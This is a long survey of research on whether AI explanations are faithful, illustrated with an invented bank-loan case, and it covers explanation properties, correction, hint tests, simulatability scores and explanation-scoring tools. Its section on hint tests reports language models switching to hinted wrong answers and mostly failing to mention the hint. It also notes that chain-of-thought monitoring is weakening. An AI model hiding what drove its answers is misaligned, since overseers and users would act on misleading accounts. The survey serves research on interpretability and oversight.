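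These experiments also used another language model as the reader, so they don't show whether people would find the new traces easier to use. The training usually lowers accuracy by one or two points, which Hase and Potts think developers could recover by also rewarding correct answers. A small run on gpt-oss-20b takes about two and a half hours and costs about $6.25 in computing. The one run they report raised the G-mean from 0.47 to 0.82.

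## What makes an explanation good in such a system

Anyone who trains or tests a system on its explanations has to decide what counts as a good one. Hase and Potts rewarded explanations that helped a reader predict the model's behaviour, while ordinary reward models give higher scores to explanations that people like. People may like an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model's behaviour, and may not like one that does.

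In an invented example, a baker asks a bank for a £10,000 loan. The bank's model scores her application at 35%, below the required 50%, and the bank sends her this letter: "Your income is modest for a loan of this size, and you have been in your job for only a year." The letter is clear and sounds sensible. A developer then alters her application and runs the model again.

| Change to the application | Model's score |
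|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Income of £35,000 instead of £28,000 | 40% |
| Four years in the job instead of one | 38% |
| Both of these | 43% |
| A postcode across the river | 61% |

Her income and her short time in the job did lower her score, so the letter contains nothing false. But it omits the deciding factor, her postcode. A higher income and more time in the job would still leave her below 50%, while a different postcode would get her the loan.

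"Quality" covers at least seven properties, and the bank could have sent explanations that had one and lacked another.

| Property | Meaning | An explanation that has it | What that explanation lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | It matches what the output depended on | "Your postcode lowered your score by 26 points" | Plausibility: most people would see no good reason for this |
| Plausibility | It convinces the reader | The letter about income and time in the job | Completeness: it omits the postcode |
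| Completeness | It covers everything that mattered | A printout of every number in the model | Comprehensibility |
| Comprehensibility | The intended reader can understand it | "Our computer gave you a low score" | Relevance: she wants to know why |
| Stability | Similar applications get similar explanations | The letter about income, sent to every refused applicant | Faithfulness, wherever income played no part |
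| Relevance | It answers the user's question | "A postcode across the river", when she asks what would get her approved | Actionability: few people would move house for a loan |
| Actionability | It gives the user something to do | "Apply again when you earn £35,000" | Faithfulness: the model would still refuse her |

Whether an explanation is actionable depends on who reads it. Knowing that the postcode was a reason for the refusal is of little use to the baker, but a loan officer can mark that reason as invalid. The letter the bank actually sent helps neither of them, because the baker may wait three years and be refused again, and the officer sees nothing to correct.

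Stability in explanations is desirable only where the model's decisions are stable. If the model has an income cut-off at £30,000, applicants who earn £29,900 and £30,100 can get different decisions, and giving them near-identical explanations would hide the cut-off.

### Keeping faithfulness apart from plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confused faithfulness with plausibility, or didn't state which one they were measuring. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to suspect it.

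People can't establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it and judging its quality, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do that wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons that experts have marked as correct doesn't work either, because a model's mistake may come from bad reasoning, which a faithful explanation has to show.

An explanation that helps users make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

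Jacovi and Goldberg also identify three assumptions behind the existing tests of faithfulness:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that gives similar answers to similar inputs reasons about them similarly.
- Each part of an input contributes independently of the others.

These assumptions can fail. The nurse's salary and age, for example, did not affect her score independently.

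Any explanation simpler than the model will misdescribe it for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore recommend asking how faithful an explanation method is, and for which tasks and inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

### Twelve properties and their conflicts

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) divides explanation quality into twelve properties, most of which correspond to one or more of the seven above.

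| Property | What it requires | Closest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Nothing but the truth about the model | Faithfulness |
| Completeness | The whole truth about the model | Completeness |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Stability |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Stability |
| Contrastivity | It shows why this outcome occurred and not another | Relevance |
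| Covariate complexity | It uses features that people understand | Comprehensibility |
| Compactness | It is short | Comprehensibility |
| Composition | Its format and organisation are clear | Comprehensibility |
| Confidence | It shows how certain the model or the explanation is | None |
| Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise | Relevance and actionability |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people already know or believe | Plausibility |
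| Controllability | The user can influence or correct it | None |

They used the list to review papers from twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, 33% supported it only with individual examples, and 22% ran a study with users. Most papers with quantitative tests measured just one or two of the properties. Among the most common was coherence, which is how well an explanation matches people's expectations. Testing coherence can't show whether the explanation matches the model.

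Nauta and colleagues don't expect any method to do well on all twelve properties. Coherence conflicts with correctness whenever the model's reasons are bad. An explanation that highlights the snow behind a wolf differs from what an expert would highlight, but it correctly shows what the classifier used. Completeness also conflicts with compactness, but that doesn't justify leaving the postcode out of the baker's letter, because the bank could have named it in fewer words than it used for her income and job.

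Nauta and colleagues discuss a proposal to make the explanation correct and complete first, then simplify it for the reader. At the bank, the developer could then check the short letter against a full list of factors.

### What feedback adds

Controllability is the property most closely related to user feedback, but researchers have rarely measured it. Nauta and colleagues found only two papers that did, both by checking whether written explanations improved after users responded to them. An explanation can improve without the model improving, however. Schwalbe and Finzel use a separate term, correctability, for a person's ability to make targeted changes to the system itself so that it makes correct decisions.

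Users can correct a system through its explanations only if they can find the fault, the system handles the correction as they intended, and they can see its effect. An explanation can be faithful to the model and still fail to meet any of these conditions.

In some text classifiers, a selector picks out some of the words and a predictor sees only those. Researchers usually accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor used nothing else, but these words can hide a fault in the selector. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is too short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it passes on only "disappointed", and the predictor classifies the review as negative.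 The user sees what looks like an innocent mistake about "disappointed" and corrects that, but the selector's bias about "Iran" remains.

They also tested whether the highlighting in real two-stage systems could carry hidden information. They trained another classifier to guess the systems' decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles with four possible topics, it guessed correctly 35–42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the positions, but a user who reads only the highlighted words wouldn't notice if they did.

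In other cases, the user can see where the fault is but cannot express the correction. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network trained on coloured digits, with a different colour for each digit. It classified every training picture correctly, but only 23% of the test pictures, where the colours no longer matched. When it mistook a zero in the nines' colour for a nine, the heatmap highlighted the zero. As with the red sports car, marking that region as irrelevant would rule out the shape as well as the colour. For more complex scenes, Stammer and colleagues built a model that lists each object's shape, size, material and colour. The user can then reject colour as a reason for one picture, one class or every picture.

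Named concepts allow more precise corrections if each name matches what the model has learned. Suppose the bank builds a concept model with no concept for postcode. Training can still push postcode information into the "steady income" score, so that people with steady incomes get 0.9 in favoured areas and 0.6 elsewhere. The officer sees 0.6 for the baker, knows her income is steady and changes the score to 1. The officer meant to correct only the income, but the model now also treats the baker as someone from a favoured area.

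Researchers call it leakage when a concept in a model carries information beyond its plain meaning. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. If the best possible accuracy is 80% and the model scores 86%, the leakage is 6 percentage points. Correcting a leaky concept can lower accuracy because the correction removes the extra information.

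*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if corrections leave the extra information in place and the model keeps the information about each concept separate. These conditions protect the model's accuracy, but they wouldn't help the baker, because her postcode would still count against her.

Even when a correction works, its effect can be hard to see. Suppose the officer marks the postcode as irrelevant, and retraining cuts its effect from 26 points to 12. If the explanation only ranks the factors, the postcode still comes first, and the officer may conclude that nothing happened. EluciDebug avoided this problem by marking the numbers that had changed. With LIME, the officer could think a correction worked when it had no effect, because the postcode's weight may drop by chance.

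### Conclusions that the explanation does not support

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) argues that an explanation's success depends on what the person understands from it as well as on what it contains. Every explanation has a limited scope, and a user who infers more from it than it supports may correct something that isn't wrong.

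Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied such misreadings in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The participants looked at the case of Alex, who had applied for a higher credit card limit and received a score of 31. They saw three explanations, one at a time:

- A feature importance chart showed how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered his score.
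- A counterfactual explanation showed changes that would give him a higher score.
- Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how his score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the researchers asked which facts had mattered most, whether a given fact had helped or hurt, what would happen if its value increased, and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. No single explanation was enough to answer all four questions.

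Participants generally understood what an explanation showed, but they rarely noticed when it didn't contain the answer to a question. All nine used the shape of the ICE curves to judge which facts had mattered most. Seven assumed that the facts in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important. With the importance chart, four used a fact's current contribution to predict what would happen if its value increased. But if the number of loans counts against someone, the chart doesn't show whether more loans or fewer would help.

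Showing all three explanations together didn't solve the problem, because people tended to stick with the one they found most intuitive and treated any agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told people why their earlier reading was wrong.

Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that checks each question against a description of what the current explanation can and can't show. If the explanation can't answer the question, the chatbot says why and then offers another explanation that can.

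Xuan and colleagues tested it in an online experiment with 316 people. Each person saw either importance charts or ICE curves. For each type, one group had only the explanation with a brief note, another had a chatbot that explained its limits, and a third had the full Navigator. The chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

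| Explanation | Recognised that it could not answer: explanation only | Chatbot that explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The Navigator also improved accuracy on the questions that the explanation could answer, by about 13 percentage points for both types. The chatbot users had therefore learned something more specific than to answer "cannot tell" more often, a habit they might have picked up because 77.5% of their own questions had been beyond the explanation's scope. They still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

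The groups with a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for some of the improvement. The experiment had no group that received a second explanation without a description of the first one's limits, so the evidence that this description is necessary comes from the nine interviews.

The Navigator did not significantly change how easy people found the explanations to understand, so a user satisfaction survey would have missed most of the improvement. The participants only answered questions and did not correct the model, but a system that accepts corrections could use the same check. If an officer marks income as the most important fault based on an ICE curve, the system could, before changing anything, point out that the curve doesn't show importance.

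### Whether faithfulness or usefulness comes first

On a strict view, an unfaithful explanation is worthless even if it seems useful. Jacovi and Goldberg are less strict and acknowledge that their imaginary classifier with the highlighted punctuation would be useful. But their example also suggests the best argument for the strict view. The users do well only because sensible-looking highlights happen to accompany right answers. If that stopped happening on a new kind of text, the explanations would mislead them without warning. The users also couldn't repair the classifier, because the highlighted words didn't influence its answers.

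Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper adds an ethical argument against designing explanations to be plausible. People who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. Designing for plausibility therefore serves a goal that users don't share, and when the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation is more like a lie than an innocent mistake.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) take the opposing view in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that explanations are valuable only insofar as they improve decisions. They prove that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideally rational person who already has both and knows how they relate to the outcome. Explanations can help only because real people don't extract everything from the information they have. Whether a particular explanation helps therefore depends on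 the people using it and their task, and can't be determined from a faithfulness score.

They propose first calculating how much anyone could gain from using the available information well:

possible gain = best expected result with the information − best expected result without it

In one example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one scores 0.5. With real hospital data, using the patient's information ideally would add about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the physician could score without it. An explanation therefore has room to help. If the possible gain were close to zero, even a perfectly faithful explanation could not improve the decisions. The researchers would next measure how much of the gain physicians achieve unaided, then test whether the explanation helps them achieve more of it.

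*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) narrows the disagreement by defining a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. This makes faithfulness a kind of usefulness. The baker's letter fails this test because it would lead a reader to expect, wrongly, that a higher income and more time in her job would get her the loan. But someone who can predict the model well may still make poor decisions with it, so the definition doesn't settle which goal should come first.

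The choice of explanation depends mainly on whether the user needs to know about the model or about the world. Someone checking a factual claim wants to know whether it is true. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a fact-checking study in which two types of explanation were about equally useful, possibly because users could consult the evidence themselves. When users can easily check the evidence, an explanation that points them to it can be useful even if the model reached its verdict in another way.

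Faithfulness matters more to an auditor looking for discrimination, a judge relying on a prediction or an applicant disputing a refusal, because they need to know what the decision depended on. The law may also specify what a lender must disclose. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for giving reasons in credit refusal notices. It argues that the choice of faithfulness test itself needs to be justified by what the explanation is about, what the rules require and the purpose of the disclosure.

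How faithful an explanation needs to be depends largely on what the user's correction will change. If an officer's correction will retrain the bank's model, the explanation must accurately show her what the model relies on. Otherwise, she may correct the weight on income while the model's decisions still depend on postcode. Faithfulness matters less when a user edits a language model's written reasoning only to get a better answer, as in Deep Interaction.

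## Measuring whether explanations are faithful to the model

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something, such as the input or the explanation, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They use this indirect method because a neural network stores no list of its reasons to compare the explanation with. The developer who changed the baker's postcode and saw the baker's score rise by 26 points did this by hand. Published tests repeat the process over many cases and turn the results into a faithfulness score. These tests make different changes, however, and the same explanation can pass one and fail another.

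### Tests for highlighted words and features

Suppose a classifier reads the film review "Not good and never funny" and gives the label "negative" a score of 0.90. An explanation highlights some of the words, which researchers call a rationale. A tester can keep only those words, or delete them and keep the rest:

sufficiency = score for the full text − score for the rationale alone

comprehensiveness = score for the full text − score for the text without the rationale

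A good rationale has low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the score, and high comprehensiveness, because the score drops when those words are removed. In this invented example, rationale A is "not good" and rationale B is "not" and "never".

| Rationale | Score for the rationale alone | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
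|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "not good" | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| B: "not", "never" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Explanation A ("not good") scores better on sufficiency, and explanation B ("not" and "never") scores better on comprehensiveness. The review contains two complaints, so "not good" alone is enough for a negative prediction, but so is the "never funny" that remains when "not good" is deleted. Deleting "not" and "never" removes both complaints and leaves "good and funny", although the two words mean little on their own. Someone who wants to correct the classifier would learn more from B, because deleting "not good" would barely change the prediction.

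Both tests also give the classifier text fragments such as "not never", which may be unlike anything in its training data. Part of any drop in the score may therefore come from how unusual the text is.

An attribution gives each feature a number, so a tester can check the numbers too. Infidelity compares the change that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

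Lower is better. When LIME used four copies of the nurse's loan application form, it attributed 35 points of her low score to her salary and 25 to her age. When it used three, it attributed 25 points to her salary and 15 to her age.

| Entry changed to a typical value | Actual change in score | Predicted by 35 and 25 | Predicted by 25 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| Age | 15 | 25 | 15 |
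| Salary and age | 60 | 60 | 40 |

If the tester changes one entry at a time, the weights of 35 and 25 have an infidelity of 100, and the weights of 25 and 15 have a perfect score of 0. If the tester also includes the last row, the ranking reverses, with the first pair at 67 and the second at 133. So even a single measure can rank the same explanations differently, depending on which changes the tester tries.

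### Why the tests disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove that measures of faithfulness can conflict even for a very simple model. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features and compare three explanations of the same output. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation first.

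They then rewrite eight existing measures in a common form, which shows that each depends on three choices: how to interpret the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons to use to test that claim, and how to combine the results.

| Measure | Claim it tests | Comparison | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | These features are enough for the answer | The input reduced to these features | One difference |
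| Comprehensiveness | The answer depends on these features | The input without these features | One difference |
| Infidelity | Changing a feature moves the score by the stated amount | A chosen range of altered inputs | Average squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Features with larger weights move the score more | Inputs with sets of features replaced | Correlation |

The last column matters because if every weight in an attribution were twice as large as it should be, the attribution would have a poor infidelity score but a perfect correlation.

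On this account, the measures test different claims, so averaging them wouldn't bring a developer closer to the truth. "Not good" is enough for the negative verdict, though the verdict doesn't depend on it. The developer has to decide which claim users will take from the highlighting and then test that one.

Someone could object that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the model's internal computation, regardless of the scores. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that people could hold rival conceptions of faithfulness like this one. Their analysis covers only attributions and rationales, and only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs.

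### The reasons on a US credit notice

The law can settle some of these choices. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice stating its principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rule, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A 2026 revision of the regulation kept the duty to send notices. But the rule doesn't prescribe a method for picking the reasons, and the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

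The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure first groups related entries into factors, such as credit history. It then compares the refused applicant with an approved one, called the reference. Starting from the reference's values, it switches the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. It averages these increases over every possible order and gives the factors with the largest averages as the reasons for the refusal.

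Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this produces an unhelpful notice. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Whichever of the first two factors switches last is assigned the whole 4, so each averages 2 and ranks below both missed payments and recent inquiries.

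| Factor | Share of the risk under the procedure | Drop in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. But if the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, correcting that entry would help her more than fixing either listed factor, and the notice would give her no reason to check it.

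Ranking factors by the last column would fix this notice but fail in other cases. Suppose the model applies a single penalty for a short credit history, heavy credit use or both, and the applicant has both. Improving only one would leave the penalty in place, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight, although together they may have caused the refusal.

The choice of reference is easier to settle. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure using a strong applicant as the reference, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone close to the approval line, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of approval. One example in the official interpretation also compares an applicant with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Six years of credit history looks like a serious weakness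 compared with 20, even if most people who barely qualify have five.

The law doesn't say how to divide a joint effect among linked factors. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help people improve their applications or correct errors. Where applicants can dispute the facts, the effect of correcting each entry seems the better guide, as long as the lender also looks for penalties that take two corrections to remove.

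### Two scores for written explanations

A written explanation may not point to particular words in the input that a tester could delete, so some tests rewrite the explanation and give it back to the model. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compares two such metrics on explanations from four language models.

The editing test makes small changes to an explanation so that it supports a different answer. The model then reads the edited version in a new session and answers the original question. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. The other metric, a combined score, averages three checks:

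- whether the explanation contains the answers to questions that the model generates from it
- whether the model's answer changes when it rewrites the explanation to support another one
- whether the model recognises that it lacks information after the tester removes key words from the question

Although both metrics use a rewritten explanation, they gave conflicting results for 48% of the explanations for a set of commonsense questions. The average across six sets of questions was 50%. On school mathematics problems, nearly all the conflicts were explanations that passed on the combined score but failed the editing test. On stories about who or what caused an event, most were explanations that failed on the combined score but passed the editing test.

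The exact rate of disagreement depends partly on the cut-off for calling an explanation faithful. The researchers counted an explanation as faithful if its combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, was in the top quarter for its set of questions. A quarter of the explanations in a set would therefore count as faithful even if all of them were poor.

A model that follows any explanation it is given would always pass the editing test, even if its original explanation had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

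The choice between the two metrics can have large effects. Dhaini and colleagues put six explanations in each prompt as worked examples. The small model Mistral-7B solved 49% of the mathematics problems with randomly chosen explanations, 43% with those that did best on the combined score, and only 8% with those that did best on the editing test. For Llama-70B, a much larger model, choosing by either metric raised accuracy from 55% to over 90%. Across all models and questions, each metric improved accuracy by only about one point on average, so neither is a dependable filter for useful explanations.

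### Tests that plant a hint

Testers can also give the model a reason to choose a particular answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint towards one answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint must have influenced these answers, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

This kind of test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reported the same problem in models that write a reasoning trace.

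*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a hint test of three commercial systems on medical questions. When the hint pointed to the right answer, all three systems were correct almost every time. The table shows the results when the hint pointed to a wrong answer.

| System | Gave the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
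| ChatGPT | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Gemini | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

A doctor who read ChatGPT's or Gemini's explanations would have had almost no sign of what had changed the answers. Claude's 51% is harder to interpret because it is a share of all the questions with a wrong hint, including the one-fifth where Claude didn't give the hinted answer. Claude could have mentioned the hint in 39% to 64% of the answers that matched it.

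However, failing to mention a hint doesn't make the whole explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a second check, which replaces traces that failed a hint test with meaningless filler. A trace passes if the answer changes, because the answer then depended on what the trace contained. Up to 72% of the failed traces passed when the hint used black squares. Fewer passed when the hint was a professor's opinion, and almost none did when it was in the question's metadata, except for one model on one set of questions.

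Like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two checks test different claims. The filler check tests whether the trace contributed to the answer, while the hint test checks whether the trace disclosed a particular influence. A user who wants to remove that influence needs the trace to disclose it, because a trace that contributes to the answer but omits the hint would lead her to correct the wrong step.

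Hint tests may also become less informative as models improve, because they can't measure a model's honesty when it ignores the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, calls this the vanishing signal problem. It cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. In the medical results, wrong hints still determined most answers, so the signal had not vanished everywhere by March 2026.

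A more lasting limitation is that planting a hint tests only one possible reason for a model's answer. Hase and Potts found that a model can learn to report such hints without explaining itself any better on related questions.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues turn their definition of a faithful explanation, as one that helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, into a measure that needs no planted hint. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The test then has four steps:

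1. Find another patient in the same data who differs in one or two features, such as age.
2. Give a second model, the predictor, both descriptions and the first model's answer for the original patient. Have it predict the first model's answer for the other patient.
3. Give the predictor the explanation as well, and have it predict again.
4. Ask the first model about the other patient and check both predictions.

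The researchers repeat this over many pairs and calculate the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.30, which means that they provided 30% of the possible improvement. An NSG of 1 means that the explanations allow perfect prediction, 0 means that they don't help, and a negative value means that they make predictions less accurate. Dividing by the possible improvement adjusts for how easy the model was to predict without explanations, so a nine-point gain from 90% would give an NSG of 0.90. It also makes the measure unstable when the starting accuracy is close to 100%, because small differences in accuracy then cause large changes in the NSG.

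Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from 2025 on 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions came from seven data sets about three medical conditions, people's incomes, employees who might quit, customers in a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers averaged the results of five predictor models, four of which were also among the 18. Explanations helped with every model, and the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. The table shows six of the models.

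| Model | Predictor accuracy without explanations | With explanations | NSG | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 36% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

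Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5–15% of cases. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it carried straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to carry straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve, sparing the women again, although the stated principle implied that it would carry straight on. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation, so the explanations may not have caused all of these errors.

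The NSG also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. It was 43% on diabetes but only 6% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30% on the dilemmas, which means a user would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

The misleading explanations did not seem to conceal social bias in particular. In the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but about equally common whether or not they differed in race, sex or age.

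### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, even if its writer knew nothing about how the model worked. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
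|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers better than another model's explanations did. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit, but GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's also cited her low salary and junior position. For a similar employee with more education and a longer time in the job, all five predictors predicted GPT-5.2's answer correctly after reading its own explanation and incorrectly after reading Claude's.

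The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions. The consistent difference supports this, but it is small. Explanations from another model, which had no access to the original's workings, produced about nine-tenths of the gain. So most of an explanation's predictive value in this test seems to come from a good general account of the question, which another model can supply.

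Part of the gain may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the original model's answer to change. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, the predictors wrongly expected different answers in 17–39% of cases without explanations and in 12–20% with them. An explanation that defends the original answer could reduce this error whether or not its reasons are accurate.

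The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 points and the three weaker ones by 11 or 12, because the stronger ones had less to learn. NSG scores can therefore be compared only if they come from the same predictors. Human readers might also gain more or less from the same text.

Reasoning traces helped less than explanations written for the user. In the Qwen models, the traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful information may have been harder to find in the traces. Traces may also record less of a model's reasoning in future. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models reason better without written steps as their underlying ability to predict text improves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)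 reports more generally that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Prediction as a stand-in for cause

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour and still give the wrong cause. Suppose the bank's model refuses people because of their postcodes, but its explanations give low income as the reason. If people in those postcodes also tend to earn less, the explanations will often predict the model's decisions correctly.

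This is hard to detect with the pairs Mayne and colleagues use, because they take the second case from real data, where income and postcode are correlated, and allow two features to differ. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to change only the postcode, as the developer did for the baker. The researchers avoid such edits because the resulting cases can be implausible. When they tried an existing method of editing single concepts on the breast cancer data, it produced medically inconsistent patients. A developer who wants to use explanations for corrections probably needs to test real cases to see whether the explanations predict ordinary behaviour, and also make single changes to find out what the model responds to.

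The main results also cover only yes-or-no questions about short descriptions built from tables. Mayne and colleagues tried the measure on questions about social stereotypes too, but extending it to free text is still an open problem, because it is unclear what it would mean to predict a model's next essay correctly. The models in these tests had no obvious reason to mislead, so we can infer little from the results about a model that does have one. Because the NSG is an average, a good score doesn't rule out the rare misleading explanation that matters most in a hospital or a court.

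### Automated quality scores and ExCritique

All of these tests require running the model again, often many times. Developers with thousands of explanations to check commonly have another AI model read and score them instead. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners about this practice. Those in industry nearly always used automated judges for open-ended text because collecting human ratings took too long. But they found the scores hard to interpret and had no good way to decide which explanations to read themselves.

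ExCritique is a visual tool for inspecting both the explanations and their scores. It deals with models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it shows three scores from 0 to 1:

visual fidelity = claims about the picture that a second model confirms / all claims about the picture

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the answers

concept attribution = relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions / all relevant things in the picture

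One question was about the relationship between a cow and a sheep. The right answer was that they compete, but the model chose "symbiotic", and its explanation also discussed competition. Concept attribution was a perfect 1.00 because the explanation mentioned both animals. Visual fidelity was 0.33, partly because a single picture can't confirm general claims about how animals live together. The scoring model rated the explanation's support for "symbiotic" at 0.915 and for "competitive" at 0.995, so contrastiveness was 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995), or 0.48. This score correctly reflects that the explanation supports both answers.

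A score can also be low for reasons unrelated to the explanation's quality. In another case, the model called a black shirt white, and contrastiveness was close to zero. The explanation was bad, but the scoring method hides the answer words before it measures support. With the colours hidden, almost nothing was left to favour one answer over another, so a good explanation might have scored just as low.

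None of the three scores measures faithfulness. The model chose its answer first and then wrote an explanation. An explanation could describe the picture accurately, cover everything relevant and clearly support the answer, even if the model had reached that answer in some other way. Developers can use the scores to find explanations that are wrong about the picture, but training a model to raise the scores would reward plausibility rather than faithfulness.

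ExCritique users can select a range on each score's chart to find unusual combinations, such as explanations that strongly support an answer but contain false claims about the picture. Clicking on a case shows the picture, the explanation and the evidence behind each score. Hossain and colleagues compared ExCritique with a spreadsheet-style tool that had the same information but only let users sort it. Sixteen people with machine learning experience, mostly PhD students, spent ten minutes with each tool looking for bad explanations or questionable scores.

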